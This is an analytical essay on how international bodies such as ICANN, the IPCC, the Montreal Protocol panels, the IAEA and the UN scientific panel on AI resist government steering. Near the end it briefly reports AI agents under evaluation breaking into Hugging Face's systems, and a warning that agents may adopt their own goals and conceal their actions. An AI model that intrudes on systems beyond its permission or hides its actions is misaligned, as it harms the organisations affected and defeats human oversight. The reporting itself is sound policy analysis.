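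The final rules address this danger by tying the higher threshold to consensus. ICANN's *Annex 11* (2016) gives special weight only to advice that the GAC adopts "in the absence of any formal objection". The GAC may still set its own procedures, but any advice it passes by majority loses that weight. An earlier draft, ICANN's *Annex 11* (2015), kept the two-thirds threshold for refusing consensus advice, which the final version lowered to 60 per cent.

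The board has sixteen voting members, so a simple majority is nine votes. The 60 per cent threshold requires ten (0.6 × 16 = 9.6), one more than before, and two-thirds would have required eleven. The nine votes that approved .xxx in 2011 would have fallen short under the new rule if the GAC had been unanimous. It was not, so the rule would not have applied and .xxx would still have passed.

Because the GAC's strongest advice requires full consensus, any government can veto it. A deadlock at the IPCC delays the text or the timetable, but a deadlock in the GAC leaves ICANN's board free to decide by a simple majority.

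The drafters also had to replace the American contract as a check on the board. They created the Empowered Community, through which five groups within ICANN, including the GAC, can reject budgets, block changes to the bylaws or remove directors. Most of these powers need the support of at least three or four groups, so governments cannot use them alone. The GAC also loses its vote on any challenge to a board decision that was based on the GAC's own consensus advice.

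### Have the safeguards held?

No government or group of governments has taken control of ICANN since 2016, contrary to critics' main prediction that authoritarian states would capture it through the GAC. The Empowered Community still has its own article in ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022).

On 28 February 2022, four days after the Russian invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke .ru and other Russian domain endings. ICANN refused within days, saying that it had to stay neutral and had no authority to impose sanctions. Under ICANN's old contract with the US government, Washington approved changes to the root zone, so the same request would have put pressure on a government that was arming Ukraine. Mueller argues that private governance has protected the registries from political struggles, and the refusal supports him, especially since Ukraine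 had a strong moral case.

The .amazon decision of 2019 is also good evidence, because ICANN's board ruled for a company over the protests of eight governments. It is an imperfect test of the 60 per cent rule, though, because the GAC's consensus against the application dated from 2013 and the GAC had since asked the board to look for a compromise.

The rules still leave governments with considerable influence. BTW Media's *GAC Advice and the Governmental Veto That Is Not Called One* argues that each step ICANN's board must take to refuse advice makes refusal harder, without giving governments the final decision. The board may accept doubtful advice to avoid a public argument with a hundred or more governments, and such cases leave little trace. Governments can legitimately steer the board in this way where they have a real public interest, such as keeping criminals from imitating a national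 health service online.

Another possible weakness is how the GAC decides its positions within the Empowered Community. Digital Watch's *GAC sessions on the implementation of new bylaws* records a suggestion that the committee decide them by simple majority, since voting in the Empowered Community does not count as advice. A majority of governments could then speak for the whole committee, though the other groups in the Empowered Community would still have to agree.

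The transfer also left some of the original complaints unresolved. ICANN remains a Californian company subject to American courts and sanctions law, and governments can still only advise it. They will have many more names to object to in its next round of new domain endings, scheduled to open in April 2026.

### The twenty-year review

When governments returned to the UN in December 2025 to review the World Summit, the United States no longer supervised ICANN. This removed one of the strongest arguments of 2005, but the dispute over sovereignty and shared governance continued. Afnic, the French registry, reports that governments contested dozens of paragraphs in one draft and then rejected a compromise version days before the deadline. The president of the General Assembly intervened, and the Assembly adopted the text by consensus on 17 December.

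The IGF gained the most from the review, which made permanent a mandate that had needed renewing since 2005. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) notes that the review's text also reaffirmed the Tunis definition of internet governance, which gives companies and civil society a role alongside governments. But a summary on the website of the RCC, an organisation of communications authorities from former Soviet states, describes the same text as supporting a "multilateral approach", the term that Russia and China use for control by governments. Because both sides can claim the text, it settles little, though the ITU's supporters did not get the transfer of powers they had sought in 2005.

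They did get a larger role for the UN Group on the Information Society, a network of UN agencies with the ITU as its secretariat. The review made it the main coordinator of follow-up to the summit. Supporters of the existing model wanted to attach a permanent advisory group of companies and civil society to it, but the proposal failed. Instead, in May 2026, the network created a consultation group of 15 to 20 members at the ITU's prompting. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, who wrote DENIC's account and has long worked on internet governance, reports that critics are concerned that a stronger UN network means a larger role for governments. The consultation group partly addresses that concern, but it can only be consulted.

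Governments are also arguing over their place in the IGF. An expert meeting in April 2026 recommended a "Government Dialogue" within the existing programme rather than a separate track for governments, because some participants fear that a separate track could eventually turn the forum into a negotiating body. Several governments have pressed unsuccessfully for an intergovernmental model since 2005. They can keep trying in the IGF because it is permanent, but controlling it would give them little power. CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* argues that permanent status "has not translated into authority".

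Some of the proposals at Doha about the 2012 treaty concerned the ITU's procedure for reviewing the telecommunications regulations, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. A new review could reopen the questions that split the Dubai conference, so states that want the ITU to stay out of the internet have reason to resist a review early.

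## What lets a body keep its mandate

ICANN's bylaws limit what governments can do to it, and the limits have held so far. Many other international bodies have written protections, such as a secretariat's right to set the agenda or majority voting. *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), an article by the political scientist Ranjit Lall, tested whether such protections work, and his *Making International Institutions Work* (2023) repeated the test with more data. In both studies, bodies whose staff are independent in practice perform better, while formal independence makes little difference.

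### Independence in practice and on paper

Lall thinks governments threaten an international body's mandate more than its staff do. Governments create a body to pursue a shared aim, but once it exists, each has reasons to bend it towards narrower interests. The staff usually gain when the body succeeds, because success attracts money and influence. Some political scientists worry instead that staff will pursue larger budgets and their own projects if governments do not watch them.

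The 2017 article measures performance using ratings that five donor governments (Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden) published between 2008 and 2013. The ratings cover 53 organisations and assess matters such as results, cost control and openness. The five governments broadly agreed with one another, and their ratings tended to match surveys that included developing countries.

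Lall then surveyed the heads of all 53 organisations, asking whether staff propose policies, draft the budget and prepare the agenda, and whether the governing body actually votes or waits for unanimity. Lall combined the answers with the share of money from sources other than governments to make an index of independence in practice, running from 0 to 6. A second index scored the same features as described in the organisations' charters and rules.

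Each extra point of independence in practice went with a rise of 0.11 in a body's average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. Independence on paper had no statistically significant link with any of the ratings. The book, which covers 54 institutions over several years, finds the same contrast. A one-standard-deviation increase in independence in practice would lift a middling institution to the 74th percentile of performance, compared with the 52nd for the same increase on paper.

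The two kinds of independence seldom go together. Their correlation is 0.35 in the article and −0.05 in the book, which uses a slightly different index. Lall calls the article's figure statistically insignificant, but a correlation of that size among 53 cases would normally be significant, so the book is better evidence. Almost half of the institutions in the book have at least one governing body that is allowed to decide by majority vote but in practice decides by consensus.

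Two food agencies in Rome have similar rules on paper but work differently. Under the constitution of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the director-general proposes policies and the members vote. In practice, committees of government delegates write the proposals, and members nearly always wait for consensus. In the FAO's early decades, Western food exporters vetoed a plan for a world food reserve that might have lowered prices. At the World Food Programme (WFP), staff write almost everything that reaches the board, and the board does vote on sensitive matters. During the Cold War, the WFP approved projects in Cuba, Vietnam and other Soviet allies. The United States disliked these projects but usually let them through because it expected to lose a vote.

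Lall attributes a body's independence in practice to its outside partners and the kind of work it does. About 1,250 non-governmental organisations help the WFP distribute food, and they lobby governments when someone tries to interfere. Pressure from charities such as CARE and Save the Children helped persuade the United States to drop its opposition to buying food near the places that need it, a practice American farmers had reason to dislike. Staff are also better protected from interference when governments find their work hard to follow. In Lall's book, institutions that design projects, run field operations or hand out resources are more independent than others.

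Bodies that help governments reach agreements score about 1.1 points lower on the six-point independence index, even after Lall controls for their partners and several other factors. Bodies that monitor compliance also tend to be less independent. This is a disadvantage for most of the bodies that reluctant states try to steer, because brokering agreements is much of what Codex and the ITU do. Technical difficulty does little to protect a body's independence if delegates sit in the room and read every draft. The science behind an IPCC summary is hard, but governments bring their own scientists to the approval session.

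### How far the finding reaches

More than three-quarters of the organisations in the 2017 article work in development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health. The IPCC, the ITU and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are not among them. Codex's two parents, the World Health Organization and the FAO, are among them but rank poorly, at 43rd and 44th of the 54 institutions in the book. Lall acknowledges that the sample is not random and advises caution about small or specialised bodies.

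The ratings also don't measure how well a body resists steering. A body can deliver food cheaply without ever publishing a finding that a government dislikes. A scientific panel that angers its largest member may still look badly managed to an auditor because its meetings overrun.

Another weakness is that the survey asked people who ran the organisations or worked near the top to describe their own independence. The head of a failing body has a motive to blame governments. Governments may also give more freedom to bodies that already work well, so that success produces independence. Lall tried to rule this out by looking only at the part of independence that technical complexity predicts, and the result held. But this method assumes that complexity affects performance only through independence, and Lall concedes that nobody can check that.

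Other research finds that formal rules do matter. *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) followed 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011 and found that those that moved towards majority voting increased their output of decisions in the long run. This is compatible with Lall's finding, because Sommerer and colleagues measured how fast a body's output of decisions grows, while Lall measured how well donors think it works. An organisation can adopt many decisions that change nothing, so counting them is a poor way to measure their depth.

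In a review essay on the book, Mansfield points out that effective organisations can have harmful side effects, and asks why governments and others keep supporting those that perform poorly. Some members of a steered body may keep funding it because it is weak, and a low rating would then be a sign that it suits them.

Lall argues that written rules fail because nobody enforces them. No court will make the FAO's members vote when they prefer to wait for consensus. ICANN is an exception that fits this explanation, because it answers to American courts. Written protections are probably more effective in a body that answers to a court, or where members expect one another to use them.

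### The Montreal Protocol: reports without approval

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gives its experts more freedom than the IPCC gives its authors. Three panels report to the member governments. One covers the science of the ozone layer, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the third the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals. Governments nominate many of the panel members, but all serve as individuals. The panels' conclusions go to the governments through the secretariat, and no plenary approves the wording.

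Article 6 of the treaty also requires the parties to review their controls at least every four years, using a new assessment. To delay a report, a party would have to persuade the others to depart from the treaty, whereas at the IPCC a few governments can hold up the timetable by withholding agreement.

The parties can then act on a report without writing a new treaty. They can tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The change, called an adjustment, binds every party, including those that voted against it, about six months after formal notification. The parties have always agreed on adjustments by consensus, without a vote. The voting rule may still have worked, as majority voting did at the WFP, because a government that expects to lose a vote gains little by blocking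 consensus.

The first adjustment, in 1990, committed the parties to ending CFC use. Several earlier events had made this easier. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in March 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists found that ozone was also thinning over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within two weeks DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. In 1989 the protocol's panels reported that the agreed cuts were too small and that industry could replace CFCs in most uses. In 1990 the parties also created a fund to pay developing countries' costs. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

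Design does not fully explain why the ozone panels kept their mandate. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest expected to sell the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Fossil fuels have far more producers and users, so the IPCC's line-by-line approval is only one of many differences between it and the ozone panels.

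The power to adjust also covers only the chemicals already on the list. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controls on HFCs, which had replaced older chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. India, China and several Gulf states objected that the subject belonged in the climate talks, where the rules suited them better. The parties did not agree on an amendment until October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda.

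The United States, which had pushed for a strong protocol in 1987, was later reluctant to give up methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to fumigate soil. Industrialised countries were due to stop using it in 2005, apart from uses that the parties judged critical. A technical committee assessed each request for an exemption, but the parties made the final decision. For 2005, the United States obtained permission to use more than a third of its 1991 amount, which was above the previous year's limit. The experts' independence protected their report, but the American government got most of what it wanted when the parties decided.

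The protocol's best protection may be that emissions can be detected from other countries. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which every country was supposed to have stopped producing by 2010, had been rising for several years. No government had declared any new production. A year later, researchers using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. Because the stations were outside China, its government could not have prevented the discovery by editing a report or refusing a visa. The Chinese authorities stepped up inspections, and emissions fell again.

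### The IAEA: wider powers with reluctant states on the board

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, depend on what each country has agreed to. India opposed strong safeguards when governments negotiated the agency's statute in 1956. Homi Bhabha, who ran the Indian nuclear programme, argued that they would bind poor countries that needed help but not countries that already had nuclear weapons. India has sat on the Board of Governors since the beginning and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections.

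Some of the treaty's supporters were also reluctant. When governments negotiated the standard inspection agreement in 1970 and 1971, West Germany and Japan wanted to protect their companies' secrets and limit the burden of inspections. The resulting agreement confined routine inspections to agreed points in plants that a country had declared. The agency could check a country's accounts closely, but it had little means of finding anything the country had left out.

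Iraq exploited this gap. It had signed the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha and found the accounts in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the agency had previously had no right to enter.

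The discovery embarrassed the agency and the governments that had relied on it. In 1992 the Board confirmed that the agency could demand a special inspection of an undeclared site. The first serious test of this power came within a year. Samples from North Korea did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had made, and American satellite photographs showed what looked like hidden waste stores. The agency asked to see them in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, and the agency never gained access to the sites despite its clear legal right to inspect them.

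In May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a broader set of powers. A country that accepts it must report on a much wider range of activities, including uranium mining and the manufacture of certain equipment. It must also admit inspectors at short notice, often 24 hours, and let them take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work.

The reluctant states on the Board had several reasons not to stop this. Iraq had made the old system hard to defend, and the Board can decide by vote. More importantly, the new powers did not threaten the states with the most to hide. India, Pakistan and Israel were outside the treaty, and the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises choose which measures to accept. The main burden fell on countries that had already given up nuclear weapons, and some of them negotiated the right to shield commercial secrets during visits.

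The protocol is also voluntary. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but Brazil and Egypt have long declined to do so. Iran signed it in 2003, stopped applying it in 2006, resumed in 2016 and stopped again in 2021. The agency therefore has its widest powers mostly in countries that have little objection to them. Von Stein found the same screening effect among IMF members.

Where the agency does have access, it can contradict its most powerful members. In March 2003 its director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The agency did not withdraw its finding, but the United States, which had argued the opposite, invaded Iraq two weeks later. In 2005 Washington tried to deny ElBaradei a third term but gave up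 when it could not find enough support.

### When membership changes the member

In September 2005 the IAEA's Board found, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. India, a reluctant state that had spent nearly fifty years on the Board, voted in favour. This is weak evidence that membership had brought India to support inspections, because the inspections were in another country and India had just announced a plan for nuclear cooperation with the United States, which badly wanted India's vote. To show that membership itself changes a state, a researcher has to find cases without a reward of this kind.

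Alastair Iain Johnston's *Social States* (2008) studies China's participation in arms-control and security forums between 1980 and 2000. Johnston chose cases in which China accepted limits on its military power, or became more open to talks that might lead to such limits, without any apparent reward or threat. The evidence includes official statements, the growth of China's arms-control bureaucracy and interviews with participants. The book distinguishes three ways in which a forum can influence a newcomer.

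The simplest way a body can influence a new member is through mimicking. When China joined the UN's disarmament talks in Geneva in 1980, its diplomats copied other delegations' procedures and vocabulary and took on similar specialist staff because they needed these to function there. China then had officials whose careers depended on arms control.

Social influence works through reputation. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, even though a ban was likely to preserve an American lead. China had carried out about 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand. China had also wanted an exception for peaceful explosions but dropped the demand late in the talks. Johnston found no sign of payments or threats that would explain these decisions, and argues that Chinese leaders did not want the world to blame them for wrecking the treaty.

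The strongest claim is that persuasion occurs, meaning that people really change their minds. Johnston's main example is the ASEAN Regional Forum, which has brought Asian and Pacific governments together to discuss security since 1994. The Chinese diplomats who dealt with it at first deeply suspected that others would use it against China. By the end of the 1990s, some of them were defending multilateral security talks inside their own government.

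Critics who see states as calculating powers read the same record differently. China finished a series of tests two months before it signed the ban, and the treaty would also stop its rivals from testing. It has never ratified the treaty, and neither has the United States. The regional forum works by consensus and asked little of its members. It also gave China a way to weaken the case for American alliances in Asia. China steered the forum too, which in 1995 changed its planned final stage from "conflict resolution" to "elaboration of approaches to conflicts" after China objected.

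Interviews cannot fully establish whether officials were persuaded, because a diplomat who wants foreigners to trust China has reason to describe a change of heart. The study also ends in 2000. In 2016 China rejected an international tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, so any attachment to multilateral rules had limits. Johnston's case is strongest for mimicking, which left evidence in offices and staff, and weakest for persuasion, which seems to have affected a small group of officials.

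Even a small group can matter. Jean Ripert credited the IPCC with a similar effect on officials before the climate treaty talks. But officials who learn how a forum works also learn how to obstruct it. Membership gave the Saudi delegation its skill at the IPCC, just as it produced the new attitudes that Johnston describes.

### What to check in any body

The cases raise six questions about whether a body can keep a substantive mandate. The evidence on each comes mostly from one or two bodies, which also differ in subject, age and membership. Because there are nearly as many factors as cases, nobody can separate the factors' effects.

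- Who writes the findings? JECFA, Codex's expert committee, kept control of its text even when governments fought over the standards. Yet scientists also write the IPCC's summaries, so expert authors alone are not enough.
- Who approves them? The Montreal panels report without government approval, and the parties have repeatedly acted on their reports. Ozone was also an easier problem than climate change, which may explain more of the difference than the procedure does.
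- Does publication need consent? The Montreal Protocol sets a timetable in the treaty, while the IPCC must agree on a new one for each assessment. But the AGGG, the IPCC's predecessor, needed no government's consent, and no government had to respond to it.
- Who pays? The IPCC's budget crisis of 2026 shows that members can use money as leverage. There is less evidence that other sources of income protect a body. The WFP received 15 per cent of its contributions from outside governments over a decade and the FAO 12 per cent, a small gap beside the difference in their independence.
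- Does the body have its own access to information? The IAEA's discoveries in Iraq and the detection of CFC-11 support this factor best. However, the inspectors in Iraq had the Security Council behind them after a lost war, and North Korea simply refused access.
- Who outside governments defends it? The WFP's charities are the clearest case, and Lall's statistics make this the only factor with evidence from dozens of organisations. Most of those organisations deliver aid, and partners may be drawn to bodies that were already doing well.

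## The UN scientific panel on AI: independent of governments, opposed by the United States

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The panel writes its own reports and publishes them without any government's approval, and governments have no power to hold up its timetable. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, governments approve every line of its summaries and have held up the timetable of its current assessment since 2024. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against the appointment of the AI panel's members.

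### The terms

The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for forty experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their countries. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They produce one summary report a year and can add thematic briefs on subjects they choose. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff may not serve.

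The panel may cover only non-military uses of AI. Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights group, warned during the negotiations that this limit could exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses.

The reports must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". On 19 June 2026, the panel's co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, took questions in the Assembly. The Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries that often speaks jointly with China, asked whether the first report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". Bengio replied that the panel makes no recommendations because it would quickly become politicised if it did, according to the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session.

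Staff from the UN's digital technology office, the ITU and UNESCO serve as the panel's secretariat. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, they do not direct the scientific work, and the findings need no UN review or approval.

### The bargaining over government influence

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations and circulated five drafts between March and July 2025. The early drafts gave governments a much larger role, as shown in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), both from CADE, a project that follows digital policy talks for civil society groups.

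| Text (2025) | Who chooses the experts | Governments' regular contact with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts, and the Assembly elects 40 advisers | Through the elected advisers |
| 15 May | A committee of 20, half of them nominated and elected by governments | A "Plenary on AI", meeting twice a year |
| 4 June | The Assembly appoints a list drawn up by the Secretary-General, who considers governments' nominations | One discussion a year in the Assembly |
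| 17 July | The same, without any mention of governments' nominations | Up to two discussions a year |
| 26 August (final) | The same, with governments' nominations restored | Up to two discussions a year |

According to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Oweke represented the developing countries in the talks, but the drafts fit this account, since the Plenary on AI appeared in May and was gone by June.

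Each side had something to gain from its position. A plenary would have given developing countries a majority, while a panel chosen for expertise alone would probably have favoured the countries that train and employ most AI researchers. The Group of 77 was not steering in the sense used here, since it wanted the panel to do more, including on technology transfer. But a plenary would also have been open to governments that wanted the panel to do less.

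Governments also scaled back the planned follow-up to the reports. The UN's draft of 24 June 2025 included plans for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, and its draft of 17 July included plans for a negotiated declaration. The final text provides only for consultations on "common understandings". The drafts do not identify who asked for each change, so readers cannot tell from them whether the United States obtained any of these limits before it let the resolution pass.

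Governments found it easier to agree that the panel should be independent of technology companies. The UN's draft of 4 June 2025 only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but three weeks later disclosure had become compulsory. Governments also wanted the panel to be independent of the UN. Oweke writes that UN agencies compete for mandates and donors' money, and that governments did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. They named no agency in the resolution, but that office now coordinates the secretariat.

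The states that set up the panel could not agree on its rules of procedure, so its forty members have had to write their own. At the IPCC, the plenary of governments sets the rules. In Madrid in April 2026, the members discussed what to do if one of them objected so strongly to a conclusion that it held up the report. They decided that any member could refuse to sign off on the final text and have the disagreement stated at the end. The rule resembles the footnote that the chairs threatened to use against Saudi Arabia in Incheon, except that here scientists, rather than governments, can dissent. According to Bengio, nobody used the rule in the first report.

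### The vote of February 2026

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, chose the 40 nominees from more than 2,600 applicants. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to a UN summary of the meeting. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

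The American delegate called the panel and the meetings that would discuss its reports a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, not "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, she also refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had picked the panel's members.

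The charge that the panel is a form of regulation is weak, because the panel cannot recommend rules. No country can have more than two of the forty members, and no member has a veto, though the panel does include nationals of authoritarian states, among them a Russian and an Iranian. The complaint about selection is stronger. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, and the Assembly received a single list to accept or reject. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian member and could not vote against one name. It said the member had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank.

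The United States had allowed the founding resolution to pass without a vote in August, six months earlier. It could have forced one, since at the same meeting it demanded a vote on another text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against, according to the UN summary of that day. In February it objected to the panel "as currently constituted", so the choice of members may have strengthened its opposition, but the delegate's complaint about the UN's competence applied equally to the founding resolution.

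Americans sit on the panel despite the vote. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists two nominees from the United States, the most any country may have. Members serve as individuals, so their government's opposition does not remove them.

China supported the panel and asked it to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI, as a core issue. Britain, another supporter, urged the members to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreement, and to publish the procedure.

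### The first report and its reception

The panel first met on 3 March and had to report by July. It split into seven working groups on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and any member could attend any group's meetings. Ressa told the Assembly that the members had about a month to argue over the text. She warned that reaching agreement among forty people had moderated the findings, so governments should read them as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

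The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. According to the page presenting the report, its main warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to regulate AI well but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. In a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

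Five days later the report went to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual meeting that the Assembly had created in the same resolution. UN News (2026) described it beforehand as talks among governments, technology companies, academics and civil society on how to regulate AI. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue cannot change the panel's text or adopt rules, but governments can decide which parts of the report to discuss. Its formal product is a summary by the co-chairs.

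A different UN commission, linked to the ITU and including technology executives, was due to meet in Geneva the next day. Common Dreams reported that its first meeting would focus on AI infrastructure, uses in health, education and disaster response, and trust and safety. Companies and governments that prefer those subjects have another forum.

Early criticism came from researchers at Umeå University in Sweden. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel presents a smooth consensus, noting only that "no member endorses every point", even though it is supposed to document disagreement. They also ask why advanced AI and catastrophic risk get more space than the harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some prominent members. They do not doubt those members'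 integrity, but want the panel to explain how it decided which subjects to prioritize.

Ressa concedes part of the first point in the remark about the floor and the ceiling. If a report contains only what nearly everyone accepts, governments cannot see where the experts differ, and the right to dissent at the end may come too late to help. The second point is harder to settle. A panel can reasonably give more space to a less certain but much larger risk, though readers need to know that it has done so.

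Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the report's definition of AI for leaving out the people who design and train the systems, and traces a drift in this direction through official definitions since 2019. Elsewhere in the report, the panel names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm, so the omission is not its general position. But definitions tend to stay in use longer than the texts they appear in. At the ITU, the people who wrote the first vocabulary for a field influenced later standards, and a definition of AI in a UN report could similarly influence laws.

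### Members with ties to the industry

Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* names two members who work in the industry, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Such members could soften findings about their employers, and the companies could learn from them what the panel is discussing.

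The case for including industry experts is that companies build the most advanced systems and fund much of the research, so a panel without them would know less about its subject. During the negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group and putting company representatives on a separate advisory council. Four members out of forty cannot decide a conclusion on their own. In June the European Union asked how the panel keeps members' employers away from its internal discussions, and Ressa listed continuing disclosure, confidentiality agreements and strict limits on access to meetings and documents. These measures are sensible, but outsiders cannot check them.

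A dispute over money arose in September 2026. On the 21st the panel published its first thematic brief, about AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Four days later Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it had assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

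The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that the panel protects these companies. The brief describes basic security practices that people had overlooked, and warns that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. But donors can influence a panel without making it friendly to a company. They may care more about some risks than others, and a panel close to them may come to share their priorities. Tucker and colleagues had raised much the same worry in July about how the panel chose its subjects.

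Publishing the members' interests would help answer both complaints. The resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, and members to keep doing so, but does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes such declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. The panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with money from the technology industry), but its preliminary report gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues propose a standing committee on conflicts of interest, rules on when members must step aside, and pooled funding, so that no donor's money pays for a particular report. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended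 creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

### What the panel cannot see

The panel's task is to assess "existing research". The resolution gives it no right to test a model, question a company or see classified work. The IAEA's discoveries in Iraq depended on inspectors who could enter buildings, and the panel has no similar power.

As a result, the panel depends on the companies it assesses. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel warns about developers evaluating their own systems but bases many of its statements about AI's capabilities on developers' figures, including benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly the tasks that AI agents can complete are getting longer. Independent studies would be better, but they take months or years, and Bengio told the Assembly that companies deploy the technology widely before such studies come out.

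The September brief shows that the panel can work quickly within this limit. It appeared within months of the incident, as an advance unedited version timed for the annual gathering of world leaders in New York, whereas an IPCC special report takes years. But Oweke notes that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The panel could analyse this incident only because it had become public, and it has no means of finding incidents that companies or governments keep secret.

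### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023. It covers a narrower subject, the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. Independent researchers write it under Bengio's direction, with a secretariat in a British government institute. An advisory group, with members nominated by more than thirty governments and international organisations, comments on drafts, as do companies and civil society groups, but the writers decide what goes in. Like the UN panel, the writers do not recommend policies.

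The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, nine days before the vote in New York. Britain, China and the European Union were among its backers. A government that backs the report supports the process but does not commit itself to every finding. The United States had backed the 2025 edition, which appeared days after President Trump returned to office, but Bengio confirmed that it did not back the 2026 one. The American argument about UN overreach does not apply here, because the report is not a UN project. American reluctance therefore probably extends beyond the UN, though the government may have had other reasons for each decision.

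Governments can comment on drafts of the safety report through the advisers they nominate, but they have no vote on who writes it. They appoint the writers of the UN panel's report but have no formal way to see a draft. The safety report depends heavily on Britain, which could end its support without consulting anyone. Ending the UN panel early would take a decision by the Assembly. The UN panel has members from 33 countries and represents developing countries better than the safety report does. Because the same person leads both efforts, agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate groups would be.

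### What governments can still influence from outside

No government, including the United States, can dilute the panel's text. Governments can steer its work mainly before and after the panel writes, and most of those opportunities remain open to a state that voted against the panel.

The UN General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the panel, during the session that opens in September 2027. It may then decide whether to continue the panel's mandate. The members' terms last until 11 February 2029, so governments could change the mandate well before they have to replace the experts. The Group of 77 makes up more than two-thirds of the Assembly and could restore a plenary of governments if it stayed united and forced a vote. The countries that opposed a plenary in 2025 would have to rely on the Assembly's preference for consensus on such matters,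 which the United States weakened when it demanded a vote on the panel's members.

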